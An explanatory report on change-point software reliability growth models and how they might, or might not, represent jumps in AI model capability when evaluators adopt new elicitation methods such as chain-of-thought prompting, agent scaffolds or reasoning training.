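# Change-point reliability growth models and jumps from new elicitation methods

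## What does a reliability growth curve measure, and what would it measure in AI elicitation?

A software reliability growth model is a curve that testers fit to the running count of faults (defects that testing can expose) they have found in a program. The count climbs quickly while faults are plentiful and flattens as they run out. Testers use the curve's shape to estimate how many faults remain and how much more work it would take to find them. These models date from the 1970s. Some later versions include a change-point, a moment when the curve's parameters change because the testers changed their strategy or the developers changed the code.

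Evaluators of AI models seem to face a similar problem. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Easy finds tend to come early here too, and evaluators have to decide when to stop. But measured capability has also jumped when a new elicitation method was introduced, which makes a flattening curve harder to trust. It is unclear whether a change-point model can represent such a jump, or whether evaluators can learn anything about it from a curve fitted beforehand.

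### The Goel-Okumoto model

Growth models usually treat fault-finding as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive randomly and independently. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, compare the process to phone calls reaching a switchboard. If the calls arrive at a steady average rate, the process is homogeneous. Fault-finding can't be homogeneous, because each fix leaves one fewer fault to find, so the rate has to fall.

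In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the rate of events can vary over time. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) defines the number of events between two moments as following a Poisson distribution whose mean is the area under the rate curve between those moments. The mean value function m(t), which is the expected number of faults found after testing effort t, therefore determines the whole process. Its slope is the intensity, the rate at which testers are finding faults at that point.

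Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed an influential form of m(t) in 1979. It needs two numbers. The reachable total, a, is the number of faults that the current method would find if testing went on without end. The detection rate, b, is the chance per unit of effort that testers find a given remaining fault. After effort t there are a − m(t) faults left on average, each with the same chance b of turning up, so new faults appear at the rate b(a − m(t)). The curve whose slope obeys that rule is

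m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)),

and its intensity is ab·exp(−bt).

In a program with a = 100 and b = 0.05 a day, testers start out finding 5 faults a day and have found half of the 100 by day 14. By day 60 the expected count is 100(1 − exp(−3)), or 95, which leaves five faults. Testers are then finding 0.25 a day, or one every four days.

Those are averages, and the spread around them matters once the numbers get small. Under the model, the number of faults left on day 60 is a Poisson variable with mean 5, so anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. There is also about a one in seven chance that the next ten days turn up no faults, so a quiet week is weak evidence of how many faults remain.

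Musa and Ackerman fit the same curve, under the name "basic execution-time model", to a worked example with 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. The fit puts the eventual total at 105, with 95 percent limits of 101 and 115. These limits are fairly tight, but they cover only random variation around the curve, not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

To decide when to stop, testers set a target intensity. Under Musa and Ackerman's procedure, they continue testing until the fitted curve shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that they have reached the target. With a target of 0.25 faults a day, testing in the baseline example would end on day 60 and the program would ship with about five faults.

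### What the curve takes for granted

The model assumes a fixed total, equal detection rates and a constant way of testing. Real projects strain all of these.

The total number of faults is fixed only if nobody adds any during testing. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (Mičko, Chren and Rossi, 2022) points out that repairs often introduce new faults and that developers, especially in agile projects, write new code throughout the test period.

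Equal detection rates are, if anything, less plausible. Some faults sit on a path that every user takes, and others need a strange combination of inputs. For cases where some faults are much more likely than others to cause failures, Musa and Ackerman offer a logarithmic curve that keeps rising ever more slowly without a ceiling, so there is no finite a to estimate. Suppose 80 faults have a detection rate of 0.08 a day and 20 have a rate of 0.002. By day 60, testers expect to have found about 82 faults and to be finding fewer than 0.1 a day. The curve is flatter than the baseline example at the same date, yet 18 faults remain instead of 5, and the current method can still find all of them. Anyone who fitted a single b to these data would probably conclude that testing was nearly finished.

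Testing is constant when inputs keep coming from the same mix, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Ideally, this mix matches what users will do. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, stresses that many models depend on this assumption: if the test environment differs a lot from the operating environment, the test results cannot account for the program's reliability in operation. Testers sometimes depart from the profile on purpose. In Musa and Ackerman's example, testers avoid redundant test cases to find faults faster, so Musa and Ackerman halve the failure intensity measured in testing to get the figure they expect in use. So b depends on both the program and how cleverly people test it.

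Despite the violations, growth curves can fit past defect counts closely. Mičko and colleagues fitted nine growth models to each of 88 open-source projects, with almost 384,000 reported defects between them. The Goel-Okumoto curve accounted for 93.5 percent of the variation in the cumulative counts on average, against 97.9 percent for the best of the nine, a log-logistic curve. These fits are weak evidence for the models, because a cumulative count can only go up and most smooth rising curves will track one reasonably well after the fact. A stopping decision depends on prediction, which is harder. Mičko and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Rahmani and co-workers, in which the Weibull curve fitted the data best and predicted worst.

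### Growth models in AI so far

Researchers have applied these models to AI, mostly to driverless cars. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode. The number of miles driven is a natural measure of exposure. Hong and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis by Merkel, who used two standard growth curves on these reports. They also describe later work by Min and co-workers, who added a flexible spline for cases where the standard curves bend in the wrong direction.

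The data also show how much the statistical model matters. Hong and colleagues report from Min's vehicle-level fits that the event rate fell over time for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stayed flat for Zoox. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same two years of data, 479 disengagements in all, with a simpler monthly regression. They found that disengagements per mile fell by about 7 percent a month at Cruise and 14 percent at Pony AI. They could not distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from zero after widening the standard errors. They widened them because Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected from a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the mean.

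The same problem seems likely in elicitation. One good prompt may unlock several related tasks at once, so the discoveries would not be independent, and confidence limits from a plain Poisson model would be too narrow.

Pan and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Faddi and co-workers on an image classifier. The experimenters fed the classifier deliberately altered pictures and counted its mistakes over successive rounds of retraining. The basic growth model assumes that testing conditions never change, but they fitted models that included the strength and mix of these attacks as explanatory variables, which helped the curve track the number of mistakes.

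In the 2026 review's account of this literature, language models are a marginal topic. The closest case is a survival analysis by Li, Krishnan and Padman of how long a chatbot under adversarial pressure goes before its first inconsistent answer, which is a time-to-failure model without a growth curve. Pan and colleagues think growth models would apply to agents that use software tools once there are field records of failures together with task-hours or tool calls, and they list growth models that account for the model version as a research direction.

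Hong and colleagues note that an AI algorithm may contain errors that no amount of testing and fixing can remove, so its reliability need not approach 1 as testing continues, contrary to what the traditional models assume. They point to a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds two Poisson processes, one with a falling failure rate and one with a constant rate.

### Counting tasks instead of faults

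These applications count failures at a job the system should be able to do. Elicitation would count successes instead. The translation in the table is a proposal derived from the definitions above and does not appear in the 2021 or 2026 review.

| Term | Software testing | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect that testing can expose | A task or behavior that the model is shown for the first time to be capable of |
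| Effort, t | Processor time | Attempts, tokens or staff hours |
| Reachable total, a | Faults that the current method would find with unlimited effort | Tasks that the current elicitation method would find with unlimited effort |
| Detection rate, b | Chance per unit of effort of finding a given remaining fault | Chance per unit of effort of solving a given remaining task |
| Intensity | New faults per unit of effort | Newly solved tasks per unit of effort |

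Applying a reliability growth curve to AI elicitation requires a rule for counting successes. The simplest is to count each task once, when the model first solves it, and ignore later successes and failures on that task. Musa and Ackerman similarly ignore repeat occurrences of a software failure when developers don't fix the fault immediately. Under this rule, the curve measures how many tasks evaluators have gotten the model to solve at least once. It doesn't measure how reliably the model solves them, so a task solved once in a thousand attempts counts the same as one solved every time.

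The rule makes one of the software assumptions unnecessary, because there are no repairs that could go wrong. However, the count depends entirely on accurate grading. If a faulty checker accepts a wrong answer, the count includes a capability that the model may not have, and nothing later in the process removes it.

When effort is measured in attempts, the Goel-Okumoto curve follows from a few simple assumptions. Suppose the number of reachable tasks is a, each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, attempts are independent, and the model gets k attempts at each task. The chance that a given task is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, so the expected number solved is a(1 − (1 − p)^k). Setting b = −ln(1 − p) turns this into a(1 − exp(−bk)), the same curve with k in place of t. If p is 5 percent and a is 100, sixty attempts per task solve about 95 of them, almost exactly as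 in the baseline example. Dividing by the number of tasks in the whole test set, including those out of reach, gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Evaluators who report pass@k for several values of k are therefore already plotting a kind of growth curve. The weak point is the assumption that p is the same for every task, because tasks in a benchmark can differ enormously in difficulty, which brings back the problem of the 18 hidden faults.

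Calendar days are a poor unit for these curves. Musa and Ackerman measure effort in execution time because a program can fail only while it is running, and Hong and colleagues suggest the number of calls to the algorithm as the time scale for AI. For elicitation, attempts or tokens suit repeated sampling, while staff hours suit writing prompts and building tools. The choice of unit can determine whether b rises or falls. If a new method doubles a small chance of success per attempt but uses ten times as many tokens on each attempt, b roughly doubles when the unit is attempts but falls to about a fifth of its old value when the unit is tokens. The days in the baseline example can be used for elicitation only if every day contains the same amount of work.

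### What a new method changes

An elicitation method is one general way of getting a model to perform. The plainest is direct prompting, in which the evaluator poses the task and takes the answer that comes back. Three later methods are the ones at issue here:

- Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or worked examples to get the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.
- An agent scaffold, or harness, is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action and feedback, so that it can run some code, read the error message and try again.
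- Reasoning training is further training, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, that makes the model work through a problem before it answers.

If the thing under test is the trained model, meaning the weights that training produced, then chain-of-thought prompting and scaffolds change how the model is tested but not the model itself. They therefore break the growth model's assumption that the way of testing stays constant. Reasoning training changes the weights, so it is closer to adding new code partway through the test period.

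This depends on where one draws the boundary of the system being tested, and a scaffold is hard to place. Pan and colleagues draw the boundary widely. They treat a deployed AI system as a combination of model, data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. They want any affected part retested after a change to a prompt, tool, model or workflow, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. On that view, a scaffold is part of the system, and even a reworded prompt puts the old curve in doubt. That seems right for certifying a product, where the claim is about one exact configuration. A narrower boundary is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what people could eventually get out of a model, because it keeps the model fixed while methods of using it improve.

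Reasoning training is an elicitation method only on a slightly odd reading, in which the object of study is the model before that training and anything people can get out of it by any method, including retraining, counts. The total of solved tasks can then carry over from the old weights to the new ones, even if no single set of weights can solve them all.

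## How does a change-point model let the detection rate shift?

Software testers also switch methods partway through a project. *Change-Point Models* (Kapur, Pham and colleagues, 2011) describes a management team that looks at two days of failure data, then adds a highly skilled tester, changes the strategy and brings in an automated tool. The Goel-Okumoto curve can't account for such changes because its detection rate is constant. In a change-point model, the rate takes a new value at the change-point, τ.

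### Two rates and one total

The Goel-Okumoto rule stays in place, except that the detection rate can now vary with time:

dm/dt = b(t)(a − m).

To solve this, let u = a − m be the expected number of hidden faults. Because a is fixed, u falls as fast as m rises, so du/dt = −b(t)u. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially. The exponent is −B(t), where B(t) is the accumulated detection rate, or the area under b(t) from the start of testing to time t. All a faults are hidden at the start, so u = a·exp(−B(t)) and m(t) = a(1 − exp(−B(t))).

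With one change-point, b(t) equals b1 up to τ and b2 afterwards. The accumulated rate is b1t before τ and b1τ + b2(t − τ) after it, which gives

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−b1t)) for t up to τ,

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−b1τ − b2(t − τ))) for t later than τ.

The two formulas agree at t = τ, so m(t) is continuous there. This makes sense because a new tool hasn't found anything at the instant someone installs it. The slope changes abruptly, from b1(a − m(τ)) faults a day just before τ to b2(a − m(τ)) just after. The number of hidden faults, a − m(τ), is the same in both expressions, so the intensity changes by the factor b2/b1. As long as b2 is above zero, m(t) still approaches a if testing continues forever. This is a rate shift, a change in b that leaves a the same. Testers find the same faults earlier or later than they otherwise would, and no new faults become detectable.

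Suppose something changes on day 30 of the baseline example, when testers expect to have found 78 of the 100 faults.

| Rate after day 30 | Found by day 60 | Still hidden | New faults per day on day 60 | Total implied by a single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no change) | 95.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 98.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 107 |
| 0.025 | 89.5 | 10.5 | 0.26 | 92 |

The last column shows where one Goel-Okumoto curve would level off if an analyst ignored the change and drew it through the expected counts on days 30 and 60. When the rate doubles, that curve overstates the total and implies eight remaining faults instead of one. The error is more dangerous when the rate halves, because slower detection looks the same as running out of faults, and the curve implies that two remain when there are really ten or eleven.

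A stopping rule based on intensity has the same weakness. With a target of 0.25 faults a day, the faster team stops around day 52 with 2.5 faults left, and the slower one stops around day 62 with ten left. To work out how many faults remain from the intensity, a manager also needs to know the current detection rate.

For elicitation, the equivalent formula in attempts is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published application. Suppose evaluators make k1 attempts at each task with success probability p1, then change the prompt so that each later attempt succeeds with probability p2. After k attempts per task, they expect to have solved a(1 − (1 − p1)^k1 · (1 − p2)^(k − k1)) tasks, where a is the number of reachable tasks. If 100 tasks are reachable, raising the success probability from 5 to 10 percent after 20 attempts increases the expected number solved after 40 attempts from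 87 to 96.

### How the models developed

*Imperfect Debugging SRGM with FDP–FCP* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate growth model, credits Ming Zhao with bringing change-point analysis into software and hardware reliability in 1993. Zhao let the failure pattern of a basic reliability model change partway through and derived a maximum-likelihood estimate of the change-point. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed failures most probable.

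The two-rate model derived above is Chang's, from 2001. Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar (2023), in *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point*, set out its equations and note that Chang treated τ as unknown and estimated it from the data along with the other parameters. Chang used least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between expected and observed counts. Chang chose least squares because the sudden change in b makes the model irregular, so the usual maximum-likelihood methods fail when the data are times between failures.

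This can happen, for example, when τ is just before the last recorded failure and b2 becomes enormous. The model then predicts a burst of discoveries at almost exactly that moment. The likelihood can keep rising as τ approaches the failure, so it has no maximum. Least squares on cumulative counts doesn't have this problem, because a single failure changes the count by only one. Supplying τ from outside also removes it, which is one reason later researchers who knew τ could go back to maximum likelihood.

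*A stochastic software reliability model with imperfect-debugging and change-point* (Shyur, 2003) drops the assumption that repairs are perfect. Each fault that testers find and fix introduces β new ones on average, so if a program starts with 100 faults and β = 0.2, testers eventually find 125. Both b and β can take new values at τ. The intensity still jumps by a factor of b2/b1, but a new β also changes how many faults testers will eventually find.

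*Software reliability growth model with change-point and environmental function* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2006) cites Shyur among researchers who take τ as given, reasoning that a project can track its testing strategy and resources. Samal and colleagues refitted Shyur's model using least squares.

Huang (2005) combined the change-point with a curve for testing effort in *Performance analysis of software reliability growth models with testing-effort and change-point*. Huang was thinking of project managers who buy a new tool or hire more people because they need to find more faults to reach a reliability target. If W(t) is the effort spent by time t, and W(0) = 0, the exponent after the change becomes b1W(τ) + b2(W(t) − W(τ)).

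The effort curve separates an increase in testing hours from an improvement in method, which can look identical on a calendar. If a team doubles its weekly hours but works exactly as before, it will find faults faster per week, and the weekly plot will bend upward. The rate per hour hasn't changed, so a model in effort units needs no change-point. If the team adopts a better tool, the rate per hour rises and the model does need one. The same ambiguity arises in elicitation whenever a laboratory adopts a new scaffold and a larger token budget in the same month.

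Huang and Lyu (2011), in *Estimation and Analysis of Some Generalized Multiple Change-Point Software Reliability Models*, extended the approach to several change-points, with perfect or imperfect repair. They wanted one model to cover both testing and the period after release, when developers generally remove faults more slowly. By the same logic as with two rates, each further change-point adds a term to the exponent, equal to the new period's detection rate times its length. Huang and Lyu estimated the parameters from real failure data. Each extra period adds another rate to estimate, usually from a short failure record.

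### Scaling the time between failures

A model with separate values for b1 and b2 doesn't specify how the two are related. Inoue and Yamada (2015), in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, relate them by assuming that the intervals between failures after τ are the old intervals multiplied by a constant, α. If α is 0.5, a wait that would have lasted four days lasts two.

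They derive the new curve from the wait for the first failure after τ. Under the scaling assumption, the chance of going t days without a failure after the change equals the chance of going t/α days without one under the old conditions. In a Poisson process, the chance of no events is exp(−expected number of events). So the expected number of discoveries in the t days after τ must equal the number that the old curve would have given in t/α days. If mB is the old curve, then after the change

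m(t) = mB(τ + (t − τ)/α).

When mB is the Goel-Okumoto curve, the exponent is bτ + (b/α)(t − τ), which gives the two-rate model with b2 = b/α. The scaling version is more general because it also works for curves that start slowly while testers learn the program.

Inoue and Yamada applied the model to test data from Windows software, with 39 faults in 21 days. The project changed the tester and added staff on day 17, so they set the change-point τ to 17 and estimated the other parameters by maximum likelihood. They estimated a total of 39.5 faults, a detection rate of 0.1147 per day before the change, and a time factor of 0.2516, which they write first as α and later as β.

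The last four days therefore count as 4/0.2516, or about 16, days of the old testing, so day 21 corresponds to day 33 on the old schedule. The detection rate rises almost fourfold, to 0.456 a day. On the fitted curve, the expected count rises from about 34 on day 17 to about 39 on day 21. Without the change, the same estimates would give 36 by day 21.

The case for a fourfold speed-up rests on about five discoveries in four days, compared with the two that the old testing would have produced. If the actual counts followed the fitted curve, this is suggestive but thin evidence, because a Poisson variable with a mean of 2.07 reaches five or more about 6 percent of the time. The staffing change, which is separate from the failure counts, also makes a real improvement plausible.

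Inoue and Yamada also assume at every stage that at least one more fault exists. In a standard model with a finite total, there is always some chance that no faults remain and the next failure never comes, so the mean time to it isn't finite. Their assumption avoids this problem but removes the curve's ceiling, so the curve would eventually climb past the estimated total of 39.5. Over 21 days the difference is small. With the same estimates, the unmodified two-rate formula gives 38.6 expected faults on the last day, and theirs gives 39.1.

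In exchange, they can calculate a proper mean time to the next failure, which is 1.7 days at day 21. Dividing 21 days by the expected count, a common substitute, gives 0.54 days, because that average includes the early period when faults were plentiful. A manager who relied on the substitute would think the software was failing about three times as often as the model implies.

The method assumes the single total of 39.5. Inoue and Yamada's equation has no parameter for faults that only the new testers could find, so a good fit can't show that there were no such faults.

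### Do change-points improve the fit?

A two-rate model with b2 = b1 is the Goel-Okumoto model, so the best two-rate curve can never have a larger squared error than the best one-rate curve on the same data. The improvement may not be large enough to justify the extra parameters, and published comparisons often change several things at once.

Zhao and colleagues fitted Huang's model to two well-known failure records by least squares. They took the change-points, week 6 for a database application and week 8 for a command-and-control system, from earlier work on the same data. On the database record, Huang's model had a sum of squared errors of 137, compared with 266 for Goel-Okumoto and 321 for a delayed S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first and then speeds up. On the other record, Huang's model had an error of 156, compared with 235 for a logistic curve and 567 for the S-shaped one.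 Another curve without a change-point has a published error of only 25.7 but also the worst R-square of the group. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, so it seems safer not to rely on either.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the change-point, because Huang's model also includes an effort curve and the competing models don't. On the database record, the fitted detection rate falls by only 14 percent at week 6, so the effort curve probably explains most of the improvement. The change-point is more likely to explain the improvement on the command-and-control record, where the rate falls by 69 percent.

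The estimated totals in that comparison matter more to a tester than the errors do. On the database record, Huang's model estimates a total of 398 faults, while the Goel-Okumoto curve estimates 760. Both fit the past counts reasonably well, with R-square values of almost 0.99, but they would lead to very different decisions about when to stop testing.

Samal and colleagues found that Shyur's change-point model fit a record of 128 failures worse than the delayed S-shaped curve, which has no change-point. The mean squared errors were 195 and 127. Their own model, which adds testing effort to Shyur's, had an error of 102. These results are not conclusive evidence against change-points, because Samal and colleagues fixed the fault introduction rates at 0.2 and 0.5 instead of estimating them, which could easily have hurt the fit.

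They also located τ, at about 11.2 on the time axis, by looking for a kink in the graph of cumulative faults. A kink is weaker evidence than a known staffing change, since random variation produces kinks too. An analyst who picks the most striking kink and then fits a curve that bends there has used the same data twice, so the fit will look better than it should.

*A heterogeneous single changepoint software reliability growth model framework* describes models whose curve type can change at τ, so that an S-shaped curve follows an exponential one, or the reverse. Earlier models generally keep the same type on both sides. In a comparison with other change-point models on ten data sets, the mixed models did better on six by the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and on eight by predictive sum of squares, which measures error on data not used in the fit. These results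 support letting the curve type change, but they don't show whether a model should include a change-point at all, because every model compared had one.

### Do they predict later data?

To test a model's predictions, researchers fit it to the early part of a record and compare its forecast with the rest. Zhao and colleagues repeated this test week by week, each time using the data so far to predict the final count. On the database record, the predictions of their change-point model, which adds a term for the testing environment, approached the actual count faster than those of the Goel-Okumoto and S-shaped curves. Their model also predicted better than the others they plotted for the command-and-control record.

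The supplied change-points weaken this result. Zhao and colleagues took the locations, "around" weeks 6 and 8, from papers whose researchers had access to the finished records, so a forecast dated week 7 may include some information from the weeks it is supposed to predict. They argue that a project team would know when its strategy changed, though, and for a live project that is often true.

The 2026 paper on imperfect debugging makes a more direct comparison by removing one component of a model at a time. The full model has a change-point, two types of fault and a separate process for correcting faults after detection. The paper estimates the model's parameters by least squares and assumes τ is known. When the model was fitted to the first 70 percent of a dataset of 136 failures from a command-and-control system, its error stayed low on the remaining 30 percent.

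When the researchers removed the change-point, the reduced model still ranked second overall. Removing either the distinction between fault types or the correction process hurt performance more. They conclude that every component helps, and the full model did generally score best, but the change-point seems to have been the least important of the three.

Their sensitivity test suggests the same thing. Changing τ barely affected the errors, which they interpret as evidence that the model is robust. It could equally mean that these data contain no sharp change. In Inoue and Yamada's example, moving the change from day 17 to day 13 while keeping the other estimates would raise the expected count on day 17 from 34 to 38. Refitting would reduce that gap, but the date of the change should still affect the fit when the detection rate quadruples.

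Other recent work replaces the fixed curve with a neural network. In *MuSRGM*, Fu, Ryu and Kim (2024) assembled networks from pieces of several growth curves, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies and selects candidate models. They tested these networks on defect records from two Eclipse projects and the networking part of the Linux kernel, setting aside the last 10 percent of each record. Their method had a lower error than every alternative, including a growth model with change-points.

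However, they also used that last 10 percent to score the candidates during the search, so the winning network was the one that did best on the test data. This makes its advantage over models that weren't chosen this way hard to interpret. Even so, its estimates of the average time between failures were too high by 49, 11 and 64 percent on the three records. The changes in these records also have no known cause. Fu and colleagues mark the changes on the graphs and note that the data don't show whether anyone planned them.

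Overall, the evidence that change-points improve prediction is modest. Huang and Lyu report good predictions from their models with several change-points, and none of the comparisons suggests that allowing for a well-documented change makes predictions worse. But a test in which the change has already happened, and the analyst knows when, measures only forecasting under the new conditions, which is much easier than forecasting across a change.

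In *Covariate Software Defect Discovery Models to Explicitly Characterize Changepoints*, Steakelum, Nagaraju and colleagues (2025) mainly criticize the field because existing models try to locate change-points after testing has finished, which makes them difficult to use for prediction. They find this odd, because the changes usually follow from conscious decisions, such as starting to test a new block of code. They instead explain the extra discoveries using measurable features of the work, including the size of the software, how much of the code the tests cover and the density of defects. They report that this method accurately predicts how long a team will need to reach a target intensity, even when changes occur along the way. A manager who has scheduled the new block can supply at least some of those figures in advance.

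## Can a shift in detection rate represent a new elicitation method?

A model with two detection rates and one total number of faults treats any new method as a faster way to find the same faults. That describes a second tester fairly well but an agent scaffold less well, because a language model that can't run code can't finish a task that depends on running code, however many attempts it gets.

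### Three kinds of jump

A new method may cause a rate shift. It may instead cause a total shift, which changes the reachable total a so that testers can find faults that were previously out of reach. The count can also take a step when evaluators rerun the whole task set with the new method and record all the new successes on one date.

Chen, Mathur and Rego's *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* presents evidence that the choice of testing method changes the reliability estimate testers get from the Goel-Okumoto curve.

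One formula covers rate shifts and total shifts together. Suppose the total goes from a1 to a2 and the rate from b1 to b2 at the change-point τ. After τ there are a2 − m(t) hidden faults, and they decay exponentially at the rate b2, so

m(t) = m(τ) + (a2 − m(τ))(1 − exp(−b2(t − τ))).

Setting a2 = a1 reduces the model to Chang's two-rate model. In the baseline example, testers expect to have found 95 of 100 faults by day 60. Suppose a new method introduced that day either raises the detection rate from 0.05 to 0.2 or leaves the rate unchanged and adds 60 faults to the total.

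| Change on day 60 | New faults per day just after | Found by day 70 | Still hidden on day 70 | New faults per day on day 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Rate rises to 0.2 | 1.0 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Total rises to 160 | 3.2 | 120.6 | 39.4 | 2.0 |

With the higher rate, testers find four of the last five faults in ten days. So few remain that by day 70 they are finding slightly fewer faults a day than if nothing had changed. With the higher total, they find about 26 faults in the same ten days, and about 39 remain.

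A fourfold rate shift multiplies the intensity by four whenever it happens, but the effect of a total shift depends on how many faults the old method still had to find. On day 60, adding 60 faults to the remaining five raises the intensity thirteenfold. On day 10, with 61 faults still hidden, the same addition would only have doubled it. So a new method can look much more dramatic to a team that had nearly exhausted the old one, even if it makes the same faults detectable.

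Steps in the count mostly result from plotting it against the calendar. Suppose a laboratory reruns its task set on day 61 using ten machines, doing ten days' worth of testing in one. If the total has risen to 160, the calendar plot goes from 95 to 121 in a day. Plotted against effort, the rerun takes up ten units, and the count climbs by 3.2 tasks per unit at the start and 2.0 at the end. The step becomes a steep slope, but it is still the same total shift as in the table. In *Software Reliability Growth Models with Testing-Effort*, Yamada, Ohtera and Narihisa (1986) point out that earlier software growth models tacitly assume constant effort throughout testing.

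Evaluators who keep only the final score of a rerun lose the order of the successes. They can still compare the score with the expected count for the ten units, about 26. But they can't see whether discoveries were slowing by the end of the rerun, which would have been evidence about how many tasks remained.

A rerun also wastes effort on tasks the model has already solved. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) address a similar problem in software in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*. They class a test case as noneffective if it neither causes a failure nor reaches any new block of code, and shrink its running time before fitting the curve. The simplest equivalent in elicitation is to leave out attempts on solved tasks and measure effort as attempts per unsolved task.

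Benchmark scores can also mislead because a score isn't a cumulative count. Suppose the old method solved 95 tasks and the new method solves 110, but fails on 8 of the original 95. The score rises by 15, but 23 tasks are solved for the first time, which brings the cumulative count to 118. Comparing published scores from before and after can therefore understate how many tasks a new method added.

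### Fitting a rate shift to a total shift

Suppose the total has risen to 160, but the analyst's model allows only one total. If the analyst keeps a at 100, the model's curve can never go above 100, but the true expected count passes 100 on day 62. So the analyst has to refit the whole record.

The size of the error depends on the fitting method. Fitting the two-rate model by least squares to the expected counts for days 1 to 70, with the change-point set to day 60, gives an estimated total of about 109 faults and a roughly tenfold rise in the detection rate. That total is twelve below the number of faults already found. Because there are sixty days of data before the change and only ten after it, the best-fitting curve stays close to the earlier data and misses the later data.

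Maximum likelihood avoids that absurdity because, for this model, it always makes the expected final count equal the observed one. It estimates 126 faults in total and a fivefold rise in the detection rate. An analyst who believed this would think that five or six faults remained on day 70, when in fact 39 remained and the detection rate hadn't changed.

Both fits underestimate how many faults remain. They account for the burst of discoveries with a much higher detection rate and few added faults, which implies that testers will soon run out of faults to find. A manager could easily stop testing just as the new method was starting to produce results.

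The errors do form a pattern, with the maximum-likelihood curve seven faults too low on day 30 and seven too high on day 60. This happens because the early record flattens near 95, and a curve with one early rate and a total of 126 can't flatten that soon. An analyst who plots the errors should notice the pattern, but may miss it by checking only the R-square, since the least-squares curve still accounts for almost 99 percent of the variation in the cumulative counts, about as much as the published fits to real failure records do.

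### Models in which the total moves

Reliability researchers have several ways to let the total number of faults change during testing. They developed these to model faulty repairs, partial test coverage and new code, so the analogies to elicitation methods below are this report's own.

In models of imperfect debugging, faulty repairs add to the total. Shyur's model ties the growth to the number of repairs, and others tie it to time. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists two such curves under Yamada's name. One follows from a total that grows exponentially, and the other from a total that grows in a straight line, as a(1 + αt). The formula for the straight-line case is

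m(t) = a(1 − α/b)(1 − exp(−bt)) + αat.

If a is 100, b is 0.05 and α is 0.01 a day, the total reaches 160 on day 60, the same as after the shift in the total in the example. But here the total grows by one fault a day, and testers have found 136 of the 160 by then. This curve never levels off, and in the long run testers find one fault a day and stay about 20 behind the total.

Elicitation might look like this when staff keep making small improvements to their prompts, each of which makes another task or two achievable. No single day brings a large change, so this kind of model can't produce a jump.

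Shyur's assumption that discoveries enlarge the total suits methods that reuse successes. Evaluators sometimes put solved tasks into the prompt as worked examples. Reasoning training does something similar on a larger scale, since it reinforces whatever led the model to answers that passed a check. In either case, one success may bring other tasks within reach. If each success added exactly one reachable task, the number still hidden would never fall, and the team in the baseline example would keep finding five a day indefinitely.

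Testing-domain models start from the observation that tests touch only part of a program. *Testing-Domain Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models and Their Comparisons of Goodness-of-Fit* defines the testing-domain as the set of modules and functions that the executed test cases influence. This domain spreads as testing goes on, at a rate that depends partly on the test designers' skill. In *Generalization of the Testing-Domain Dependent NHPP SRGM and Its Application*, Park, Hwang and Fujiwara (2007) explicitly assume that testers can detect only the faults in code that their tests have covered.

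A simple version shows how this changes the curve. Let u(t) be the number of faults inside the domain at time t. Testers then find new faults at the rate b(u(t) − m(t)). If the domain takes in the remaining faults at the same rate b, then u(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)), and the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)exp(−bt)).

This is the delayed S-shaped curve. *Discrete Time-Space Stochastic Mathematical Modelling for Quantitative Description of Software Imperfect Fault-Debugging* (Shatnawi and Shatnawi, 2021) gets the same curve from a different process, in which developers first detect a fault and later correct it, so a good fit can't show which process produced the data.

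Testing-domain models seem the closest match for an agent scaffold because each tool adds part of the task set to the domain. A code runner lets the agent attempt tasks that require running a program, and a browser lets it attempt tasks that require information from the web. Adding tools one at a time widens the domain gradually, while adopting a finished scaffold widens it in one step, which is a total shift. In the example, all 160 tasks exist from the beginning, but the domain contains only 100 of them until day 60.

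Nam and Kim (2006), in *An Imperfect Debugging Software Reliability Growth Model with Change-Point*, come close to representing a new scaffold. They add a change-point to earlier testing-domain models, building on those that Ohtera, Yamada and co-workers published in 1990 and a 2003 version by Fujiwara and Yamada that allows for faulty repairs. They apply the change-point to the detection rate, but the testing domain would also have to jump to represent a scaffold that arrives all at once.

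Researchers also use change-points to model changes to source code, which reasoning training resembles. Shatnawi and Shatnawi say that the rate of removing faults may change suddenly because developers add, delete or modify code. These edits can also add or remove faults, so one would expect the total number of faults, a, to change too. But their equations keep a the same on both sides of the change-point and let only the rate and the probability of a perfect repair change.

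They tested the model on 100 faults from the first release of a Tandem computer project and set the change-point at week 11 by reading it off the graph. The model fitted better than four models without a change-point, and the fitted rate was lower after the change. Since the model has no parameter for added faults, this result doesn't show whether the code changes added any.

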